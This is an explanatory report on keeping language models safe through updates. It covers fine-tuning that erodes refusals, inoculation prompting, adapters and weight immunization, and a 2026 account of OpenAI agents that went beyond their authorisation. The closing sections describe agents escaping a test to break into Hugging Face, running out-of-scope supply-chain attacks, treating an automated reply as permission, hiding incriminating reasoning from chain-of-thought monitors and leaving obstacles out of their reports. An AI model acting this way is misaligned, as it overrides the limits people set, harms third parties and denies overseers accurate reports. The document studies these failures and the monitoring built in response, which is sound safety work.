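The Qwen derivatives resisted harmful requests slightly better than the original, by 0.7 points on average. However, all four refused more harmless requests, and their average score on these fell by 20.1 points. One of them gained 18.5 points on harmful requests and lost 29.7 on harmless ones. A test using only harmful requests would have made this much less useful model look like a clear improvement.

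General knowledge and reasoning scores fell by more than nine points on average in both families. So earlier evidence that a model lacks some dangerous ability may hold up better after ordinary fine-tuning than evidence about its refusals. That evidence would not apply if somebody fine-tuned the model to give it that ability.

### Proving in advance that an update is safe

A developer could avoid some retesting if it could prove which changes to the weights are harmless. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. Before the update, a program searches for a region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights meets a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy on a task. The developer can then train on any data, by any method. If training takes the weights outside the region, the program moves them back inside.

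Suppose a filter scores each request by multiplying two features by two weights and adding the results. It blocks any request that scores above 1. The weights are 2 and 1, and a harmful request has the value 1 for both features, so it scores 3. Now suppose new training may move each weight by at most 0.5. If training pushes the first weight down to 1.2, the program sets it back to 1.5. The lowest score the harmful request can get is therefore 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the filter will still block it.

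A neural network has far more weights, but the method works the same way, calculating the lowest and highest values each layer could produce. Checking a region takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

The calculation covers only the examples that the developer checks. The developer must add a statistical margin to extend the claim to other examples from the same source. With 1,000 randomly chosen examples that played no part in selecting the region, the margin at 95% confidence is about 3.9 percentage points. A claim of 90% accuracy would therefore require the worst accuracy anywhere in the region to be at least 93.9% on those examples.

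Proving that any version B inside the region meets the standard would solve the main problem in the calculations for self-driving cars, where the developer had to estimate the chance that version B was no worse than version A. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such proofs could support the updates that the FDA reviews in advance.

So far the method has worked only in modest cases, namely small image classifiers and hate speech filters. For the filters, the researchers trained a single layer on the output of large commercial models, which they left unchanged. In deeper networks the calculated limits become looser, because uncertainty about the early layers grows as it passes through the later ones. The safe region may then allow almost no change to the early layers. Nobody has yet used the method to guarantee that a complete chatbot will keep refusing harmful requests.

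Even a proof about a whole chatbot would cover only the property and the kinds of requests the developer specified, so it would not rule out deliberate attacks or unforeseen hazards.

### Adding safety back with an adapter

Other researchers try to restore safety after fine-tuning instead of proving that it survived. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) start with a safe model and deliberately weaken the safety of a copy. They then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the weakened copy answers harmful requests as the safe model would. They keep the parts of the adapter in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones.

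The developer can attach this adapter to any fine-tuned model with the same architecture. The developer then uses a few safety examples to adjust the adapter's strength, which is one number per selected layer. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reused adapter. When Wang and colleagues tested one model, skipping the adjustment raised attack success on one benchmark by only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

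Fine-tuning five models on four simple tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, raised their average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%. With the adapter, the rate fell to 28.44%, while accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%.

Results varied widely around the average. Attack success fell by 21.5 points for one small Qwen model but by only 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B. In two of the five models, attack success with the adapter remained slightly above its level before fine-tuning.

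The results also depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge rated about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned model as successful. A different judge, given a sample of 2,400 answers, counted 80 successful attacks, or about 3%, and 11 with the adapter. The adapter reduced successful attacks according to both judges, but a developer could not tell from these figures whether the repaired model was safe enough.

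Han and Takahashi's audit included a similar patch that needs no training. They compared a safe model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then used the difference to adjust the weights of its derivatives. This raised the Llama derivatives' average score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it. Wang and colleagues tested only single text questions, not long conversations or tool use.

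Both methods may reduce the work needed to repair each new version, but the developer still has to test the result, as with any inherited safeguard.

### Safety from earlier in training

If models lose their refusals because developers add them late, adding them earlier may help. The researchers who built SafeLM, a small language model, did this in its initial training data. They rewrote moderately unsafe web pages in safer terms and turned the worst ones into refusal examples and educational articles. SafeLM keeps its refusals well during later training, but it is weak at almost everything else, and few developers would train a large model from scratch to get the same protection.

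Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer this protection to ordinary models. An ordinary model, the student, writes answers to prompts taken from SafeLM's training text. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word closer to SafeLM's. The student also trains on ordinary instructions to keep its other abilities.

Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on grade-school mathematics and measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests:

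| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Ordinary model with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student trained on answers that SafeLM wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student trained on its own answers with SafeLM's guidance | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Before the mathematics training, the two student models looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, attacks succeeded three times as often on the one trained to copy SafeLM's answers. Testing the models only before the mathematics training would have missed this difference. A developer that expects customers to fine-tune its model should therefore fine-tune a copy itself and test that copy before release.

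The same can be true of dangerous knowledge. Shang and colleagues compared two ways of removing hazardous biology knowledge from a model. With a standard method that removes knowledge after training, the model scored 28.1% on a biology test. With guidance from a teacher model that had never learned the material, it scored 31.3%, so the standard method looked slightly better. After mathematics training, the scores were 36.3% and 32.0%. The first model had partly regained the knowledge, although the new training included no biology.

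These measurements come from a single teacher and don't guarantee protection. The protection was weaker when the student was from a different model family. For Llama-3-8B, attack success after mathematics training was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary safety training. The protection also failed against deliberate misuse. Once harmful examples made up 20% or more of the fine-tuning data, the student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training, although SafeLM itself was much more resistant.

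### Models that keep learning after release

Fine-tuning at least produces a finished version that somebody can test, whereas a model whose weights changed while people used it would not have one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it, and after six months the original test results no longer describe when it refuses.

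Testing the assistant continuously would help, but it might also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it needs retesting, logging what it has learned, and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that keep it safe. Ideally, the limit on drift would be a region of weights proven to be safe, if researchers could calculate one for a large model.

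In January 2026 the group thought learning of this kind was still some way off for frontier models. In an October survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also describe the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed. But they point out that an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, can change in other ways. It may save memories, write new tools for itself, or turn a successful piece of work into a standard procedure. If we count these as part of the version, the agent becomes a new version whenever it saves something that affects its later behaviour.

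According to Chen and colleagues, legitimate information can become dangerous when an agent keeps it too long or applies it too widely. Suppose a user lets an agent delete some old log files, and the agent saves a note that deleting logs is allowed. Weeks later, while working on a shared server, it finds the note and deletes records that a colleague needs. Neither testing the agent with an empty memory nor proving that its weights were still in a safe region would reveal the problem.

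Developers have more control over saved notes than over weights, since they can read a note and delete it. They can also test an agent with the memory it has built up, or restore it to a saved state they have already tested. But deleting one note may not be enough if the agent has already copied it into a procedure or shared it with other agents. Chen and colleagues therefore call for continued testing after a repair, to check that the problem doesn't return as the agent keeps learning. They found little evidence from such testing in the research they reviewed.

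## Training a model on the hazard to make it resistant

The fine-tuning in the last section weakened models' safety by accident. Developers can also train a model on a hazard deliberately, in the hope of making it more resistant. Researchers describe several such methods as vaccines, inoculation or immunization, so here they mean the comparison with immunity fairly literally. The methods do quite different things:

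| Method | What the developer does | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled falsehoods | Adds false claims to the training data, each marked as false and paired with a correction | The model accepts or repeats misinformation |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for an unwanted trait in the prompt during training, then leaves the request out | The model picks up that trait from flawed training data |
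| Immunization of released weights | Adjusts the weights before publishing them | Other people train the model to do something harmful |

None of the papers below claims that these methods let a developer drop later safeguards. A developer might still hope to relax some of those safeguards, so it is important to know how much protection each method gives and when it fails.

### Falsehoods labelled as false

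The method most like a vaccine comes from Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They argue that language models learn the style of misinformation as well as its claims, including patterns such as invented citations and questions with false premises. Deleting particular false claims from the training data would leave those patterns in place, so they propose making labelled falsehoods 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning data.

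To test this, researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They fine-tuned four small open models on these pairs mixed with 30,609 truthful questions and answers, so the corrected claims made up 5% of the training data. On 200 false claims that the models had not seen, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, while general knowledge scores fell by only half a point. Larger shares helped less and lowered general knowledge scores more. At 20%, one model rejected 85% of false claims, but its general knowledge score fell from 58.4 to 55.2.

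The protection was strongest on the subject used in training. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false scientific claims and 61.8% of false political ones. The original models had rejected between 41.5% and 51% of false claims overall, so the training probably helped in all three fields.

These tests have a serious gap, because a model that called every claim false would score 100% for rejection. All the claims in the vaccine data are false, so the models may have learned to distrust claims in general. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunized models might refuse legitimate questions, but they report no test of how often the models reject true claims. They also compare the immunized models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the truthful answers alone, so the truthful answers may explain some of the improvement.

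The researchers expect immunization to reduce the burden on filters that check a model's output. This is the closest any of these papers comes to arguing for lighter safeguards. As a rough calculation from their averages, suppose a filter catches 90% of the false claims that a model fails to reject. Before the training, 54.2% of false claims got past the model, and 5.4% would have got past the filter too. After the training, 24% would get past the model and 2.4% past both. If the developer then removed the filter, 24% would get through, more than four times as many as before the training. But the developer could switch to a cheaper filter that caught only 78% and still let through no more false claims than before the training.

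That is a reasonable case for relaxing a safeguard if the new claims resemble the ones in the test. If a model trained only on health claims faced political ones, the cheaper filter would have to catch 86%. Raza and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring for new misinformation, give models "booster" training when it appears, and use immunization alongside existing safety training.

### Asking for a trait in order to avoid it

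Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that teaches a model both something useful and something unwanted. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) starts with a harmless example, a set of mathematics questions in English whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. The aim is for a model to learn to write in capitals without also learning to answer in Spanish.

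One question says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The answer works out the total, 72, in capitalised Spanish. Training then goes as follows:

1. The developer leaves the question and answer unchanged but puts an instruction in front of them: "You always speak in Spanish."
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on all the questions and answers in this form.
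3. The developer removes the instruction and tests the model on unrelated questions.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained in this way, almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever capitalised. In Tan and colleagues' tests of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of answers were in capitalised English after training with the Spanish instruction, compared with 2% after training with a neutral one. The test prompts included a request to be concise. Without that request, the 75% fell to 35%, so the result depends a good deal on the test prompt.

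Asking for Spanish during training keeps a model from learning it as a habit, and Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model more when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the Spanish word that begins the answer a 1% probability without the instruction and 95% with it. In standard training, the push to raise the model's score for that word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about twenty times weaker. Training with the instruction therefore does little to make the model speak Spanish in general, but it still teaches the model to write in capitals, which the instruction doesn't mention.

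To test this account, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B an association it could not have had before, teaching it to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on more German answers. If those answers came with a neutral instruction, the model began answering in German even when told "You are Bob", but if they came with "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the "You are Alice" instruction gave no protection. This is good evidence that the instruction works through what the model already associates with it. A similar experiment with Spanish and capitals was less clear, because one of the two invented names had a much weaker effect than a plain description of the trait.

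### Inoculation against misalignment

The more important experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it. One contained insecure code, one contained answers that exploit how a task is scored, and one contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They put the same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before every example.

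In all three cases, the inoculated models gave far fewer misaligned answers to eight general questions, but still gave one very occasionally. The models trained on insecure code kept writing it, because the instruction targeted the broad misalignment, not the code. A business that inoculated a coding assistant this way would still have to check the code it wrote.

The instruction also has to describe the problem. A "placebo" instruction that was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention flawed code did not work. In another experiment, half of 12,000 coding examples contained a hidden trigger and insecure code, and training on them made the model misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. Telling the model during training that it was evil did little to prevent this, but saying that it was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked well, even though the instruction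 didn't identify the trigger. A developer therefore needs to guess what kind of problem the data has, but doesn't need to know exactly what it is.

Inoculation may also make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a benchmark of such requests, the inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than models fine-tuned without inoculation, although the difference was not statistically significant. Tan and colleagues had expected inoculated models to refuse somewhat less often, since the method trains them to follow bad instructions. They suggest inoculating a model before its safety training, which assumes that the safety training will still take place.

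### New traits and old ones

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting the Gradient* that inoculation mostly can't remove a bad trait a model already has, which matters to developers updating an earlier version. They compared inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in words during training, with preventative steering, which instead adds the trait to the model's internal activity. They calculated what to add by subtracting the model's average activity on "not evil" answers from its average activity on "evil" ones, and they stopped adding it after training.

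Grant and colleagues used another model to score the results for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.7 after training on strongly evil answers with no defence. Inoculation reduced this to 31.6, and steering reduced it to 33.3. On moderately evil data, each defence reduced the score from about 34 to 2 or less.

When they repeated the training on a model that was already strongly evil, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with training without a defence, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7. These runs drew inoculation prompts at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, but it lowered a moderately evil model's score by only about 9 points, from 34.3. Inoculation is therefore a way to keep new data from adding a fault, but a developer shouldn't count on it to repair one already in the starting weights.

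The defences also limited the model's learning of harmless traits. When every evil answer in the training data was in capitals, a model without a defence used capitals in 99.4% of its answers. Inoculation reduced this to 54.8% and steering to 50.8%. Stronger versions of either defence blocked nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

The study partly supports the explanation based on surprise. Inoculation prompts made the evil data less surprising to the model, reducing the average loss, a measure of surprise per token, from 3.70 to 3.36. But steering raised the loss to 3.97 at a strength that protected the model about equally well. Reducing surprise therefore can't be the only way to keep a trait from spreading, and Grant and colleagues say there is still no complete account of both methods.

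They also found that much of the evil that remained after training disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation). The protection therefore depends partly on context, and a trait absent under one prompt may appear under another.

### Traits that come back

Tan and colleagues had already found that some prompts could bring back misalignment in their inoculated models, including one that only described the model as a writer of code. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, mentioning a security class prevented emergent misalignment, and Tan and colleagues think this worked as an accidental inoculation. They found that the resulting model gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when a prompt mentioned teaching such a class.

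*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even an instruction that forbids the trait can bring it back if it is worded like the original instruction. An evaluator who uses ordinary prompts could easily miss this, just as they could miss a hidden trigger.

The weakness matters because companies use the method. Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production training. Africa and Holmes (2026) say in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

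Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, which they train to produce only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and freeze it, then train a second adapter on data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second one less toward learning it. The developer then discards the frozen adapter, and users have no instruction to imitate.

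In one case, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, to teach it to answer in French without making it misaligned. The new method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model used French about as often. In three experiments where ordinary inoculation had left many prompts that brought back the unwanted trait, the researchers searched for such prompts and found no new ones with the simplest adapter. An automated audit of twenty conversations with each model also found none, though the researchers consider this weak evidence.

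Adapters can also handle traits that no instruction will produce. An inoculation prompt that asks for hate speech has little effect on a model that refuses to write it, but an adapter trained on hate speech avoids this problem.

Across nine experiments, the simplest adapter preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with more elaborate designs preserved more, but some prompts could bring the bad trait back. The uncertainty in the averages is also large, and Riché and colleagues describe their adapters as "not a complete safeguard".

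Africa and Holmes replace the words of the inoculation prompt with a new token, the unit in which a model reads text, that users cannot type. They add the token to the model's vocabulary and teach the model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, leaving all the model's other weights unchanged. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning and remove it before release.

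The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Reckless advice and unpopular tastes.** After ordinary inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, typing the original English instruction made 12 to 32% of answers misaligned in the cases that allowed a fair comparison. With the invented token, at most 8% were misaligned. For Qwen and sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.
- **Sycophancy.** The method failed. Qwen endorsed users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without any inoculation and 17.7% with the English instruction.
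- **Harassment.** The method failed here as well. When users typed the English instruction, the models produced more harassment than after ordinary inoculation.

None of 21 kinds of typed prompt brought back much of the dangerous advice on sports and finance. But when Africa and Holmes used full access to the weights to search for prompts, they recovered a good part of it from two of the three models. Those prompts looked very strange or asked openly for bad advice, and the researchers expect an ordinary input filter to catch them. Their defence therefore works best with another safeguard in front of it.

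They also put the token back into a finished model, and the trait returned, so the training had hidden the trait rather than deleted it. Africa and Holmes see this as a possible advantage for abilities that a developer wants to keep for trusted users, such as knowledge of cyberattacks. In a safety assessment, though, the model should count as still having the trait, with the protection only restricting access to it.

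A rival method does delete the trait, by sending harmful updates into parameters the developer later removes. The trait leaked less with this method in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the method also deleted more of what the developer wanted to keep. In one test, Gemma showed the wanted behaviour in 13% of its answers after this deletion, compared with 89% with the invented token. In the same series of tests, the adapters described by Riché and colleagues made the trait harder to bring back in two of three models but erased the wanted behaviour, a worse result than their own experiments suggested.

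### Released weights that resist harmful training

The developer controls the training in the methods above, but loses that control once the weights are published. Immunization is meant to make other people's harmful training fail.

The developer first simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. The developer then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack as ineffective as possible while keeping the model's ordinary abilities about the same. The developer releases the adjusted weights and hopes that real attackers will do no better than the simulated one.

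Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested what happens when real attackers do something else. They examined four immunization methods (IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CONDNUM) on image generators and image classifiers. For the generators, the "harmful" ability was imitating an artist's style without permission. They tested only CLAMP on language models.

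Protection is the percentage by which immunization lowers the attacker's result. If an attacker's images reach a similarity of 0.60 to an artist's work when the attacker starts from the ordinary model, and 0.48 when starting from the immunized one, the protection is 20%. Even images in an unrelated style have some similarity to the artist's work, so the score does not have to fall to zero for the style to be lost. In the published samples, a drop of this kind was enough.

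Li and colleagues first repeated the attack that each method was designed to stop. Then they changed the attacker's training data, one training setting, or the starting weights (without changing the model's output).

| What differed from the simulated attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Training images and captions | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| One training setting | 3.5% | 9.2% |
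| Starting weights | 8.1% | 9.6% |

*Average protection over five artists' styles, calculated from the results for each artist.*

MIMA, which protects several styles at once, did worse. Its average protection was 20.8% against the expected attack and −5.3% after a change in one training setting. A negative figure means attackers did better with the immunized model than with the original.

The classifiers showed a similar pattern. In one case, an attacker could train the ordinary model to identify flowers with 42.7% accuracy, but could get only 33.5% from the model immunized with CLAMP. Slightly changing the training images raised the immunized model's accuracy to 39.3%. There were exceptions, such as one car-recognition task where CONDNUM kept about 27% protection even against altered images.

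Simulating more kinds of attack did not help against new caption wording when Li and colleagues tested it with IMMA. They immunized the image generator against five differently worded captions. Protection averaged 18.8% when the attacker used one of those five, but only 8.8% with other wording, about the same as the 9.1% without the extra preparation. Simulating the attacker's new training setting did not restore the protection either.

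Immunization still made most attacks on the image generators somewhat less successful, which could help against people who follow a standard recipe. But an attacker who has the weights can try several approaches in private and keep the best result, so the result against the strongest attack is more informative than the average. Li and colleagues warn that published results may give a false sense of security because researchers usually test immunization under conditions close to those they designed it for. Similarly, the good record of Ariane 4's guidance software applied only to the conditions that engineers had assumed.

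### How far the comparison with vaccines holds

In both people and models, protection depends on what the earlier exposure contained. A past infection protected people less well against omicron BA.1 than against earlier variants, and training on false health claims protected models less well against false political claims than against false health claims. Immunizing a model's weights gives even narrower protection, because an attacker can defeat it by changing how they train the model, even when the developer anticipated the exact harmful ability the attacker wants.

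In some of the experiments, earlier exposure also made the effects of later exposure worse, as can happen with dengue infections. MIMA's negative scores are the clearest example, although the effects were small and varied between runs.

Inoculation prompting has little in common with a vaccine besides its name. A vaccine prepares the immune system to recognise a pathogen, whereas an inoculation prompt reduces how much the model learns from bad examples. It doesn't make the model better at recognising or resisting the trait in those examples, which may be why the method does so little against a trait the model already has.

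The comparison with vaccination fails most clearly after a model is released. When a vaccinated person catches a new variant, their immune system can produce new antibodies during the infection and retain the ability to make them afterwards. A model with fixed weights can't adapt to a new attack in this way, and an attacker who has the weights can change them directly.

The model can adapt to a new attack only if the developer notices the attack, collects examples of it and trains the model again. The boosters that Raza and colleagues propose would work this way. Each booster would also involve fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals, so the developer would have to test each new version for more than its resistance to the latest falsehoods.

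## OpenAI's agents in 2026, before and after known failures

In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. After each discovery, the company added safeguards, stopped work or held back a model.

### An early pause and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI reported problems with an unreleased model built to work by itself for long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When staff used it for other work, it sometimes got around its instructions and restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI took it offline, built new safeguards and then returned it to use.

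In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised OpenAI for stopping a popular tool and for its candour. But he argued that while using failures to find the underlying problem may work, patching one symptom after another leaves the tendency in place as models get better at acting on it.

The same month, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the models became focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. Like the paused model, they pursued a task past the limits people had set.

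OpenAI had apparently seen this tendency before, but its monitoring seems to have had gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later expanded monitoring beyond high-risk internal use and the training of frontier models. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, which fell into neither category.

Other organisations were also slow to learn the lesson. From 25 to 28 July, after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cyber evaluation with live internet access. AISI's report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of these actions. It adds that AISI gave the agents internet access to download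 tools but did not explicitly tell them how they could use that access.

### The safeguards of August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its next model, Astra, reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. So OpenAI was applying the lesson to a new model before it had caused any known trouble.

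On 18 August the company described broader changes. It had stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let this work resume only after assessing each workload. It also isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

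The new monitoring worked in stages:

1. Classifiers inspected a model's internal activity at every token it produced.
2. If they found something suspicious, automated investigators examined the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. The system aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false. Otherwise OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

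With the last step, OpenAI made an unexplained alarm a reason to stop. In Tyler, by contrast, the cancer centre put its Therac-25 back into service because engineers could not reproduce the fault.

The monitoring requirement applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. This was a better response to the July incident than watching only for a repeat of it, because the rule would cover new models based on what they could do, whether or not they resembled the agents that had caused the incident.

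### Fewer flags and more simulated attacks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The Gemma results suggest it was right to do both. OpenAI reported that Astra was much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

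The second claim had some support from a simulation using 54,218 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. If flags were independent and equally likely for both models, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

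AISI then found that a severe behaviour had become more common. It had tested Astra before release, and on 28 September it published a comparison with two earlier models. The agents were carrying out a security test with a defined scope, and AISI counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside that scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who use it.

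| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks | not reported | 73 | 34 |
| AISI runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI ran the test in a simulation, so the agents could not harm a live system. It switched off the cyber classifiers that would normally block such attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the agent started with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra therefore started after the authorised approaches had already failed, which is probably rare in ordinary coding work. This may explain why Astra received fewer flags overall but carried out more attacks in AISI's test.

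Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a follow-up in which AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

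The 0% for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the model was safe, because AISI ran a smaller set of tests on it and the model may have lacked the skill to complete an attack rather than the inclination to try one.

AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Because the classifiers were off, the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the released product would do this. But if the classifiers stopped the same share of attacks by both models, about 4.6 times as many of Astra's attacks would get through as Sol's.

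OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. The August system examined internal activity and actions as well as the chain of thought, but OpenAI still could not assume that a monitor that worked on Sol would catch as much on Astra.

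### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, even though OpenAI had strengthened the isolation in August. The monitoring worked as intended and flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a control that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research team has no way to stop its own work.

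Detection had clearly improved since July, but containment had failed again. Detection is easier to improve by learning from incidents than containment is. Even if a developer closes every gap it knows about, a model needs to find only one more to escape. A monitor has a better chance against an unfamiliar escape because it can react to what the model does after escaping.

OpenAI was slower to share what it knew with the people affected, and other organisations can't prepare for a failure that the developer hasn't told them about. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and accessed non-public files. Vanguard reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and said it should have given Australian agencies its preliminary findings sooner.

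### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it told users about the work it had done.

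The model had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement Jain called avoiding "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope.

The two can conflict. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 200 of its tasks. In 180, the obstacle is ordinary, such as a program crash, and the user wants the agent to keep trying. In the other 20, it is a deliberate restriction, and the agent should stop and ask.

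| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up at an ordinary obstacle | 90 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Gets round a deliberate restriction | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The new version finishes 72 more of the ordinary tasks, which users would notice immediately, but it exceeds its authorisation five times instead of once. If the developer rewards the model only for finishing tasks, all five violations count as successes, so training encourages them. To finish more tasks without exceeding its authorisation more often, the model must learn to distinguish the two kinds of obstacle.

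OpenAI's own tests found a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public did. The model followed a released model by a few weeks, so OpenAI might have reused earlier test results, as it once did for a late change to o1. If it had, it would have missed the problem. With the 2025 GPT-4o update, the public found the fault after release.

Outside experts welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, though with reservations. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

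The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, gave some reason for that concern. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This seems close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, so it made the model's refusals of high-risk requests stricter.

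### Tests that models recognise

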